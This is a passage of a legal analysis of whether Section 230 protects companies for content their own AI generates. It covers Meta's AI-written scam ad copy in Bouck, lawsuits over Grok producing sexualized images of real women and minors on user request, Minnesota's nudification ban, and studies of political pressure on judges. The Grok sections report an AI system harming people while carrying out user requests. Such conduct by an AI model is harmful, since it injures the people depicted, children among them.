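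Since the dismissal was without prejudice, the investors could sue again, but federal securities law would be a hard route. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, for aiding someone else's fraud, so the investors would have to show that Meta itself "made" the false statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court defined the maker as whoever has ultimate authority over a statement, including its content and whether to communicate it. Oranburg thinks that a platform whose AI assembles an investment ad may meet that definition. He concedes that no court has addressed the argument, and it looks difficult where a scammer ordered the ad, paid for it and could have withdrawn it. Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for the content, so a company could lose that protection without being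 the statement's maker.

A smaller suit might do better, because SLUSA applies only when a suit seeks damages for more than 50 people. An investor who lost as much as Bouck did could sue alone under state law and cite the March ruling.

On July 17 a second judge of the same court, William Orrick, dismissed *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*. The investors in these cases had bought two other Chinese stocks and also blamed Meta's advertising tools, including its AI. They lost nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. Orrick agreed with Seeborg that SLUSA barred the claims. WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that represented Meta, counted three consecutive victories in the stock-promotion cases, a count that leaves out the March ruling in *Bouck*.

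Investors in two related cases appealed soon after a judge dismissed both in a single order, as Mealey's reported in *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). The cases are almost certainly *Daigneau* and *Irving*. The Ninth Circuit can decide the appeals on securities law alone, and Section 230 is likely to matter again only if the investors win.

No appeals court has reviewed the March ruling in *Bouck*, and none is likely to. Under *California v. Meta*, Meta could not appeal immediately, and by the end of June it had won. No later court appears to have followed Seeborg on Section 230. In June a federal judge in Baltimore held that the statute protected Meta from a suit over scam real estate ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). That ruling does not directly contradict Seeborg's, because fraudsters created the ads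 and Maryland is in the Fourth Circuit, where *Zeran* and *M.P.* are binding. Goldman told American Banker that he regards *Forrest* and *Bouck* as outliers, and that the Ninth Circuit keeps rejecting attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to algorithms. The Ninth Circuit has done so for recommendations, but it has not yet considered an ad that the defendant's software partly wrote.

*Forrest* is now in discovery. Unlike the *Suddeth* advisers, Forrest alleged that Meta's tools shaped the ads. SLUSA, which was an obstacle for the *Bouck* investors, is not one for him because he is suing over the use of his identity. His case may therefore be the first to produce evidence of what Meta's AI adds to a scam ad. Santa Clara County also sued Meta over scam ads in May 2026, though Goldman thinks Section 230 could still protect the company in that case.

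### Is a tool neutral if it only answers a prompt?

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who write for the law firm Katten, make the fullest case against the March ruling. (They attribute it to the Central District of California, but Seeborg sits in the Northern District.) They point out that courts have protected advertising tools that suggest keywords and leave the choice to the advertiser, even when the company knows that some customers are breaking the law. They argue that a generative tool should have the same protection because it also depends on what the user asks for and works the same way whatever the user's purpose is.

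The argument covers only half of what makes a tool neutral. A neutral tool also leaves the choice of content to the user, and Advantage+ Creative writes sentences that the user did not supply. Nobody had told the software that anything was proven, yet it wrote the line about a "proven system." The falsehood does come from the scammer in the sense that an honest adviser with a good record could run the same line without deceiving anyone. But a human copywriter who added that claim for a client would plainly be one of the ad's authors.

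The critics have a better argument about the advertiser's final decision. If scammers look at several generated versions and pick one, they are doing something similar to what the prankster did in *Carafano*. How similar depends on whether advertisers approve each version before it runs. If they do, they adopt every word, but Meta's software still wrote some of them, and the statute's words "in part" count against the company. If the software varies the ad for each audience automatically, as the investors alleged, nobody outside Meta chose the final text.

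Baran and colleagues also think Seeborg went further than he needed to. They write that he could have held that Meta materially contributed to the ads without calling the text Meta's own creation. They consider the difference "monumental" because a company that helps someone else's fraud is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, while the creator of a false advertisement can be directly liable even if it didn't know the ad was false, under laws such as the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising.

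Whether Meta created the text or materially contributed to it did not matter for Section 230 in *Bouck*, because a company loses the protection either way. The distinction does not decide liability either, since each claim has its own requirements. The investors sued for aiding and abetting, and Seeborg required knowledge even though he had called the text Meta's creation. In the June order, he described his earlier ruling as one about material contribution. The critics' warning has more force for suits by competitors, because the Supreme Court has said that deceived consumers cannot sue under the Lanham Act's false advertising provision.

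The distinction would matter when an AI tool improves the wording of a lie without adding to it. Suppose the forum user who accused Holt presses a button that rewrites the post in smoother sentences. If the test is who created the text, the forum may lose its protection because its software wrote those sentences. The forum keeps its protection if the test is who contributed to what makes the text unlawful, because the accusation is still the user's. Seeborg did not have to choose between the tests, because the plaintiffs alleged that the tool's sentences were both new and false.

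The critics suggest that *Bouck* may reflect "an increasing wariness about the AI boom." Seeborg was impatient with Meta, writing that it could not deny "with a straight face" that the Subramanian ad looked fraudulent. But a judge merely looking for a way to hold the company liable probably would not have dismissed *Suddeth* on the same day, or *Bouck* itself in June.

A more serious weakness in the March ruling is that the investors never had to show which false statements the AI wrote. The lines about a proven system came from a journalist's experiment. In June, Seeborg said the investors bought because of the false claim that Subramanian and other well-known people were endorsing the groups. If the scammers uploaded her name and picture, they made that claim themselves, as the scammers did with the fake endorsements in *Suddeth*, and the AI may have added nothing that any investor relied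 on. If the software combined her face with the promises, Meta's share in the false claim was much larger. The case ended before discovery could show which happened.

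## Sexualized images made by Grok: the lawsuits and Minnesota's ban

The facts are clearer in the disputes over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, than they were in *Bouck*. Users gave Grok photographs of clothed people, and it returned sexualized pictures of them. Victims have sued in New York, California and Arkansas, and Minnesota banned the technology by a combined vote of 197 to 1. No court has yet decided whether Section 230 protects xAI.

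### What happened on X

xAI built Grok into X, Musk's social network, in December 2024, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Paying subscribers could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok posted the result as a public reply. A year later the company opened image generation to everyone on X. Lawyers for the victims allege that Grok then produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors, often in response to instructions such as "Remove her clothes." xAI restricted the feature again on January 8, 2026.

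*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a study estimating that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualized" covers more than nudity, so this is not a count of fake nudes. xAI says that in 2026, through late July, it suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material.

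Musk promoted the trend at one point, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). X's head of product boasted of record engagement, according to Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026). California's attorney general and European regulators opened investigations. The Take It Down Act's removal duty did not begin until May.

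### Who made the picture?

Within days, Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, identified the legal question as whether a generative model creates its output or only hosts someone else's content. The user supplies the photograph and the instruction, the model makes the image, and X publishes it, all of which bear on the answer.

xAI's best argument is that users are responsible for the images. A person who tells Grok to undress a classmate in a photo came up with the harmful idea and chose the victim, much as the prankster did in *Carafano*. xAI has begun suing such users, and in its complaint against Minnesota it describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create." But under *Roommates.com*, a user and a company can both be providers of the same content, so proving that the user is responsible does not rule out the company's responsibility.

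xAI's main problem is that Grok creates the part of the picture that makes it unlawful. The original photograph shows no naked body, so Grok has to add one. In the example of Anna Holt shown in handcuffs, the company could at least argue that the user's false idea of an arrest did the damage. The user's idea matters less here, because if Grok refuses the request, the sexualized picture doesn't exist. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that Section 230 would protect X if a third party had created the image, but doesn't automatically apply when people use X's own AI tools.

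xAI could still call Grok a neutral tool, since the software handles a request for a bikini much as it handles one for a winter coat. Under *Roommates.com*, though, a company can lose the protection by encouraging unlawful content, and the plaintiffs say xAI did. One complaint, quoted in Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026), alleges that the company "has made explicit content part of Grok's DNA." The company sold a "Spicy" mode and listed it as a risk when its parent, SpaceX, prepared to go public. In its defense, xAI says that Grok's image tool has rigorous protections against undressing real people.

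If a user downloads a picture from Grok and posts it, Section 230 probably protects X from liability for hosting the user's post, even if xAI is liable for making the picture. In many of the January cases, however, Grok's own account posted the picture. X could argue that xAI is a separate company and therefore "another" information content provider, since the statute does not mention common ownership. That argument is untested, and a judge might answer that X helped develop the pictures by building the image generator into its replies. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not protect xAI.

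### St. Clair v. xAI

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI did not take the pictures down when she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The suit describes Grok as a dangerously designed product and a public nuisance. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has long brought product claims against technology companies. Goldberg told Ars Technica that victims want changes on every Grok platform, which are hard to win in a lawsuit. A nuisance claim gives a court some power to order such changes.

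The complaint tries to preempt a Section 230 defense by arguing that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation," The Verge reported. xAI did not respond to that point. On the same day, it sued St. Clair in Texas for breach of contract, because its terms of service require users to bring their claims there. According to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, xAI contends that she accepted those terms by asking Grok to remove the pictures. xAI had updated the terms the day after she put the company on notice. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms do not apply because she is suing over what other people had Grok make, not her own use of it.

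The New York court has so far favored xAI on where the case belongs. After xAI moved the suit to federal court, a judge denied St. Clair's request for an immediate order against the company and asked why the case should not go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). By July the court had ordered the transfer and refused to postpone it while she asked the Second Circuit to intervene, a request the judge thought was unlikely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI's contract suit is before Judge Reed O'Connor in the Northern District of Texas. St. Clair asked him to dismiss it, calling it "jurisdictional bullying," and in August xAI urged him to keep it.

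Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users' lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas, although the company's Bastrop headquarters is outside that district. Republican presidents appointed 10 of the district's 11 active judges, and plaintiffs can narrow the pool of possible judges by choosing the division where they file. Judge O'Connor, who has handled several suits involving X, has owned Tesla stock. Eric Goldman told KQED that the company was "doing a form of judge shopping." X has not explained why it chose the district.

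A transfer can also change which interpretation of Section 230 applies, because a federal trial court generally follows its own appeals court on questions of federal law. A court in New York would follow *Force*, and one in California would follow *Roommates.com*. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, gave MySpace broad protection in 2008 in a suit over the sexual assault of a girl by a man she had met through the site. But in 2023 seven of its fifteen judges voted to reconsider the ruling for Snapchat in *Doe v. Snap*, and its members include Judge James Ho, who dissented in the case over the Texas filtering law. xAI may get a friendlier trial judge in Texas, but it is unclear whether the courts there would interpret Section 230 more favorably.

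### The class action in San José

On January 2 a South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). She sued xAI on January 23 in the Northern District of California, where the case is before Judge P. Casey Pitts. Three other people have joined her. An Ohio woman alleges that Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days, and a New Jersey man found two altered versions of a shirtless photo.

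The fourth plaintiff, called South Carolina Roe in the court papers, learned in February that police had arrested her father on child abuse material charges. She alleges that he had used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. He did not share them on X, so her claim does not involve hosting. xAI could invoke Section 230 against her only by arguing that her father alone was responsible for creating the pictures its software made for him. She is also not alleged to be an X user, so xAI has no obvious contract with her to enforce.

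The original complaint includes claims for defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation, emotional distress and the use of the plaintiff's likeness, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. If xAI raises Section 230, the plaintiff can argue, as the parents who sued Snap did in *Lemmon*, that the design claims concern the company's own product design and not its role as a publisher. That argument doesn't cover the likeness claims. Like those in *Suddeth*, they fall outside the intellectual property exception, so whether Section 230 bars them would depend on who created the pictures.

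xAI's known motions in the case have been about names, timing and location. It opposed letting the four plaintiffs use pseudonyms. The court allowed them on July 30, partly because critics of Grok's deepfakes had commonly faced harassment and because Grok could make more pictures of anyone whose name became public, according to internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* (2026). xAI then asked Pitts to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings or send it to Texas. It argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and had kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs answered that xAI had produced no picture of the sign-up screens, and that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes.

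On September 28 Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Six weeks earlier, Judge Beth Labson Freeman, also in San José, had refused to transfer a privacy suit against xAI. PPC Land (2026) reported that she found Grok's sign-up page and chat screen did not display the terms prominently enough to form a contract. Three other judges in the district have enforced X's Texas clause, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on what each user saw.

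Keeping the case in San José matters for Section 230 because Judge Pitts let part of *Forrest* continue against Meta. Grok adds content that no user uploaded, so a Section 230 motion to dismiss would start from a weaker position than Meta's did. If xAI lost that motion, it ordinarily could not appeal immediately under *California v. Meta*.

### The suits on behalf of children

Three teenagers from Tennessee filed a separate class action against xAI in California on March 16. The next day, Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the case could test the boundaries of Section 230. By July, an amended complaint listed five children as plaintiffs. The children want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs Grok turned into sexualized images or videos, according to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026).

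Two Arkansas families also sued in July over pictures of their daughters under 15. Another proposed class action in California alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images Grok made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, Section 230 should not matter much to that part of the case, because choosing training data is not publishing. xAI does not appear to have invoked the statute so far in any of the children's suits.

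The Tennessee plaintiffs rely partly on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of federal crimes involving child abuse images sue for damages. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, but the First Circuit held in *Doe v. Backpage.com* that this exception covers only prosecutions, not private suits based on criminal statutes. A child suing a company over an image might therefore have to overcome Section 230, even though federal prosecutors charging the company over the same image would not.

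The teenagers also sue under federal trafficking law, where the FOSTA exception may help them. The exception requires plaintiffs to show the company's own conduct. In *Does v. Reddit*, users had posted the abuse images, but here Grok allegedly made them, so the teenagers can cite what xAI itself did. The trafficking claim is still harder to make out because sex trafficking involves a commercial sex act, and a child whose school photograph a stranger altered did not take part in one. The Masha's Law claim fits the facts better, and xAI can defeat it under Section 230 only by showing that it had no part in creating the pictures.

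### Minnesota bans the tool

Representative Jessica Hanson's bill, HF 1606, responded to the case of a man who had used an AI tool to make pornographic images of more than 80 women he knew. Three of the women testified to a House committee in February. Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on May 7, and it took effect on August 1.

Under HF 1606, website operators and software developers may not let people use their products to "nudify" an identifiable person. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the definition, which has two parts:

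1. The altered or generated image shows an intimate part that the original image did not show.
2. It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person depicted.

Under Minnesota's criminal code, intimate parts include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breasts, and the state reads the ban to cover software that puts a clothed man in a Speedo. The bikini picture in the San José case would probably count too. The law exempts work that requires substantial human skill, such as careful editing in Photoshop.

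The definition makes Section 230 a poor defense. Subsection (e)(3) would block Minnesota's penalties if the pictures were entirely users' content. But the law applies only when the finished picture contains something the original photograph lacked, and Grok generates that part. xAI would have to argue that the user alone created it by typing an instruction.

### A suit without Section 230

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Its arguments for blocking the law all came from the First Amendment. It contended that the ban restricts speech because of its content and reaches too far, covering pictures with no nudity, pictures that adults consent to, and satire such as a politician redrawn as a shirtless strongman. It also objected that a company could be liable without knowing about a violation, and that Minnesota could rely on narrower laws,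 including the Take It Down Act.

Ellison replied that those laws apply only after the harm is done. Somebody has to find the picture or identify its maker, and more than half of victims do not know who made the picture. He argued that the law does not cover satire because nobody mistakes it for a real photograph. That argument is strong for an obvious cartoon but weaker for a realistic fake that people know from context is a joke. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to Musk and to apps that undress people, but it agreed with xAI that the law was not narrow enough.

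X Corp., the Musk company that runs X, had made a different choice when it sued Ellison in April 2025 over a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread realistic deepfakes to influence an election. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230. xAI had bought X the month before, so both suits came from the same corporate family.

The election law exposed X to penalties for posts that its users had written or uploaded, the situation Congress had in mind in 1996, while HF 1606 exposes xAI to penalties for what its own software makes. The simplest explanation for why xAI did not make a Section 230 claim is that its lawyers saw this difference. xAI may also have wanted to avoid an unfavorable ruling that victims could cite, a concern that may have influenced Google in *Starbuck*. xAI has not explained the choice, and it could still raise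 Section 230 as a defense if Minnesota tries to fine it.

Ellison made an argument that could help xAI in San José. To argue that the law regulates a product and not speech, his office quoted the Ninth Circuit's statement in *Dyroff* that "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others" are not themselves content. It added that helping users generate content "is all that Grok Imagine does." That reasoning was why Section 230 protected the website in *Dyroff*. If Grok only helps users make their own content, the pictures are the users' content and not xAI's, which is what xAI would need to prove.

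Elsewhere in the same brief, the state argued that Grok's process is so automatic that the human contribution is irrelevant, an argument that helps the victims. Neither statement binds the victims, because they are not parties to the case. A state trying to avoid the First Amendment can thus weaken the case against Section 230 protection.

xAI has been more consistent. By calling the pictures its users' creations, it can claim to defend their free speech and keep a Section 230 argument available. The state's answer is that xAI cannot speak for people whom it bans and sues for making the same pictures.

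### The refusals and the pause

In his first ruling, on July 31, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until a court can hear both sides. The company had waited almost three months after Walz signed the law, and Frank wrote that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate," according to *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

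On September 4 the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law for the rest of the lawsuit. He again found that the delay suggested there was no irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State," noting that legislators had passed the law almost unanimously and that xAI did not dispute the harm from such images. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

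Frank openly gave weight to political support when he cited the vote, which is rare for a judge in an AI dispute. He was applying the ordinary rule that a court deciding whether to suspend a law considers the public's interest in enforcing it. He did not use the vote to interpret Section 230 or the First Amendment.

xAI appealed and won a pause. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

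The order is hard to reconcile with the court's recent decisions. Earlier in 2026, the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction in *Maixner v. Eidsness* because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation. It also upheld a refusal to block Minnesota's election deepfake law in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a suit by other challengers. The judges may have thought xAI's free speech claim was strong enough, or the possible fines large enough, to justify a pause, but outsiders can't tell which.

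None of the three rulings needed to address Section 230, and no reported passage mentions it. Frank based the decision on delay and harm, and the Eighth Circuit gave no reasons. If the appeal succeeds, the most likely reason is that the First Amendment protects some of the pictures that HF 1606 forbids. A ruling on that ground would not make the pictures the work of "another information content provider," so the victims in California could still argue that xAI created them.

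## Does political pressure explain the courts' caution?

In 2023 Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley predicted that judges would hesitate to extend Section 230 to doubtful cases while the political branches were scrutinizing it. No AI company has since persuaded a court that the law protects text or images its own model composed, which seems to support their prediction. But only one judge, Richard Seeborg in *Bouck v. Meta*, has ruled on the question. The companies in *Garcia*, *Walters* and *Starbuck* never asked the courts to decide it. Some of the courts' apparent caution is therefore caution among defendants, and a political explanation has to account for the behavior of both judges and defendants.

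### How politics could reach a judge

The best-known theory is that judges fear being overridden by Congress. Epstein, Segal and Victor's *Dynamic Agenda-Setting on the United States Supreme Court* explains that some scholars think justices interpreting a statute consider how the other branches are likely to respond, as well as the statute's text and history. A judge inclined to protect a chatbot might therefore rule more narrowly to keep Congress from undoing the ruling, perhaps with a law much harsher than the judge would like.

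Hearings could also influence judges by informing them about harm. Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 what chatbots had written to their sons. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss is supposed to work from the complaint, so testimony should matter only if a lawyer includes it there. News reports, though, can make it into a judge's opinion. The ad copy about a "proven system" in Seeborg's *Bouck* opinion came from a Reuters journalist's experiment.

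Judges notice public opinion too. In an interview for Clark's *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009), a Supreme Court justice said, "We read the newspapers and see what is being said." Most state trial judges have a more direct reason to care, because they face voters. All but 11 states hold elections for trial judges, according to *Electoral Connection in Court*. Federal judges serve for life, so they cannot lose their seats over public anger, but a trial judge who hopes for promotion needs a president's nomination and the Senate's consent.

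Politics may also affect which defenses lawyers raise. Jess Miers, the law professor who argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, said in February 2026 that the government regards the law as "a mistake they never want to make again," SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Lawyers who agree with her may leave out a Section 230 defense to keep their client's chatbot from becoming the test case, and the judge then has no such defense to rule on.

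An active Congress can also make judges less willing to narrow Section 230 themselves. The trial judge in *Anderson*, the Ninth Circuit majority in *Gonzalez* and Judge Katzmann in *Force* all thought narrowing it was a job for legislators. In the Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts* (2026), Eric Goldman says courts are "emboldened by the fact that it's a statute," because Congress can correct them if they go too far. He thinks platforms have therefore won faster and more decisively under Section 230 than they would have under the First Amendment. The same bills could make one judge cautious and lead another to defer to Congress, so a case's outcome alone can't show that politics caused it.

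### What studies of judges have found

Tom Clark, a political scientist then at Emory University, identified every bill introduced in Congress from 1877 to 2006 to limit the power of the courts. He compared the number of bills each year with the number of federal laws the Supreme Court struck down the following year, controlling for changes in the Court's membership. The Court struck down 284 laws in that period, and his model predicts it would have struck down about 143 more if nobody had introduced such bills.

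These bills rarely pass. Clark argues that the justices, who depend on other officials to carry out their decisions, treat a burst of hostile bills as a sign that they are losing public support. *Judicial Guardians*, a 2024 study, gives a similar account: justices see an occasional bill as campaigning but many bills as a warning. Clark found a clear effect only when the Court and Congress were on the same political side, presumably because an ally's attack is harder to dismiss as a bluff. Some of his checks gave weaker results. When he added polling data on confidence in the Court, he had only 32 years of data, and under an alternative statistical method the effect in those years was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

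Clark's finding applies poorly to a trial judge interpreting Section 230. The bills he counted attack the courts, whereas the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act and the sunset bill would change a statute, not judges' powers. He studied decisions to strike down laws, and he describes the evidence that Congress constrains the Court's readings of ordinary statutes as "mixed at best." A judge who dismisses a lawsuit also doesn't need elected officials to carry out the decision, so losing their support matters less. The finding does support the political explanation in one respect, because Section 230 has prominent critics in both parties and nearly every judge therefore hears complaints about it from political allies.

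A study of decided cases can miss the ones a court avoided. Supreme Court justices choose which cases to hear, so a law they are reluctant to strike down may never come before them. In *Pulling Punches*, Harvey and Friedman (2006) addressed this problem by following every law Congress enacted between 1987 and 2000, not just those the Court reviewed. They concluded that Congress did constrain the Court's constitutional rulings. Trial judges have much less freedom to avoid a question that a company raises in a motion. But the chatbot cases present a similar problem, because the defendants decide whether a judge will consider Section 230. A count of rulings would miss any effect that politics had on the defendants.

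Christiansen and Eskridge's *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2014) is the main evidence on how often Congress reverses the courts on statutes. They counted 275 Supreme Court decisions that Congress overrode in that period, including some where it changed the rule only for later cases. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998. According to SCOTUSblog, they agreed with Richard Hasen, a law professor who had studied the same decline, that partisan polarization was the likely cause, but they expected Congress to recover. They suggested watching whether Congress would reverse *Vance v. Ball State*, a 2013 ruling on workplace harassment, within the decade, but Congress did not.

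In their data, Congress was also more likely to override a ruling if the justices had divided closely, rejected a federal agency's interpretation or invited Congress to act. The Justice Department or another agency was noticeably involved in 70 percent of the overrides, and Congress adopted the agency's view in three-quarters of those. A Supreme Court ruling that Section 230 protects chatbots could well have all these features, since the justices disagree about the statute and both the Trump and Biden administrations have argued for narrowing it.

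A federal trial judge has less to fear from political pressure. An appeals court will normally correct a bad trial ruling long before Congress notices it, and since *Loper Bright* an agency's contrary reading does not bind the judge. Congress did respond to an appeals court in 2018, when it passed FOSTA after the First Circuit had read Section 230 broadly and protected Backpage. A judge worried about Congress would avoid that kind of ruling, but Congress has narrowed Section 230 only that one time in 30 years.

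The strongest evidence that politics changes trial judges' decisions comes from criminal sentencing. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon 2004) examined 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. Judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. They gave longer sentences as the vote approached, which added at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time. Huber and Gordon explain that voters know almost nothing about judges but do hear when someone who received a lenient sentence commits another crime.

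The effect is not universal. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states and tested for the effect in those for severe crimes. They confirmed it in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three states in their sample that others had already studied. They ruled it out in Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota, and their results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive. Virginia, the tenth state, does not elect its judges. The effect was stronger where judges faced more competition.

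Tracie Cason, who decided *Walters*, is an elected judge in Georgia. Judges there run every four years, but from 2012 to 2016 only 13 percent of the races had a challenger, according to Dippel and Poyker. If she felt pressure from voters, she still ruled for OpenAI. *Patterson* fits better with the idea that elections influence judges. New Yorkers elect their main trial judges, and the one who refused to dismiss the suits sat in the county where the gunman had killed ten people. But two of the five appeals judges who reviewed that ruling would have upheld it, so the judge may have found the legal argument convincing.

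Sentencing also differs from interpreting a statute. Pennsylvania judges have wide discretion over sentences, which defendants can appeal only on narrow grounds. An appeals court decides what Section 230 means without deferring to the trial judge, who must follow that court's precedents.

### Counting Section 230 rulings

If political pressure were narrowing the law, platforms should have been winning less often as the pressure grew. The available counts do not show this, but they are old and rough. Zaher (2021), in *26 Words*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Chicago, drew a random sample of federal decisions from 2010 to 2020 and kept the 140 in which Section 230 was a main issue. Courts granted the protection in 111 of them (79.3 percent), with almost the same rate in trial and appeals courts. The rate dipped slightly in 2019 and 2020, when politicians were attacking the law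 more, but two years of a small sample are weak evidence. An earlier study found a rate of 59.8 percent in 184 decisions from 1996 to 2009. The two studies are hard to compare because the earlier one included state courts and Zaher left out decisions in which Section 230 was only a side issue.

The Internet Association, an industry group, reviewed 516 cases in 2020 and found that Section 230 was the main ground of decision in only 42 percent. Goldman (2020), in *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases*, explains that judges have a lot of freedom in how they resolve a case. Some reject or skip the Section 230 defense and then dismiss a hopeless suit for another reason. This happened in *Bouck*, where Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in March 2026 but dismissed the case under securities law in June. Goldman also found 977 decisions citing the statute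 in a legal database in July 2020. The number had grown fairly steadily, and he estimated the true total at 1,200 or more.

All these counts end before ChatGPT's release. For later years, the main sources are collections by people who follow the subject, such as Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, which covers about 30 rulings from summer 2025, some for platforms and some against.

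Complaints that judges were weakening Section 230 began before the national campaign against it. In June 2016, *Section 230 Under Attack*, published on the industry-backed Disruptive Competition Project's site, warned that court decisions were chipping away at the protection. In January 2017, Goldman's *Ten Worst Section 230 Rulings of 2016 (Plus the Five Best)* predicted that people would look back on 2016 as the law's "high-water mark." FOSTA came more than a year later, and Trump's executive order more than three years later. Some political pressure already existed, however. State attorneys general had asked for an exemption in 2013, and Kosseff (2017) noted that advocates wanted Congress to cut back the law because of cybercrime and online harassment.

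Platforms also did not start losing as soon as the criticism grew. In March 2020, Proskauer's *Online Platforms Sidestep Claims over User Content Decisions and Social App Functions* (2020) reported that they were still winning "despite continued scrutiny." One of its three recent examples was the suit over Snapchat's speed filter, which the Ninth Circuit revived the following year in *Lemmon*, after Trump had signed his order and Justice Thomas had published his first opinion on the law. That timing could support a political explanation, but the reasoning does not, because the judges asked what duty the claim was based on, as their court had done in *Barnes* in 2009.

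### The rulings compared

The table lists the main rulings since 2023. A company "raised" Section 230 if it asked the court to rule on the defense. The last column notes references to Congress, legislators or public concern, and a dash means none is known.

| Date | Case | Court | Section 230 raised? | Result | Congress or public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Gonzalez v. Google* | U.S. Supreme Court | Yes | No ruling on Section 230 | — |
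| Aug. 2024 | *Anderson v. TikTok* | Third Circuit | Yes | Defense rejected for recommendations | The 1996 Congress |
| Feb. 2025 | *M.P. v. Meta* | Fourth Circuit | Yes | Defense accepted | "Widespread concern" about Facebook's algorithm |
| May 2025 | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Georgia trial court | No | OpenAI won under defamation law | — |
| May 2025 | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal trial court, Florida | No | Most claims went forward | — |
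| July 2025 | *Patterson v. Meta* | New York intermediate appeals court | Yes | Defense accepted | The 1996 Congress |
| Mar. 2026 | *Bouck v. Meta* | Federal trial court, California | Yes | Defense rejected at this stage | — |
| Mar. 2026 | *Suddeth v. Meta* | Same court and judge | Yes | Defense accepted for most claims | — |
| Apr. 2026 | *Doe v. Meta* | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Defense accepted | — |
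| July 2026 | *Starbuck v. Google* | Delaware trial court | No | Suit went forward | — |
| July and Sept. 2026 | xAI's suit against Minnesota | Federal trial court, Minnesota | No | Judge refused to block the ban | The state legislature's nearly unanimous vote |
| Aug. 2026 | *California v. Meta* | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Appeal dismissed as premature | The 1995 bill and 1996 conference report |
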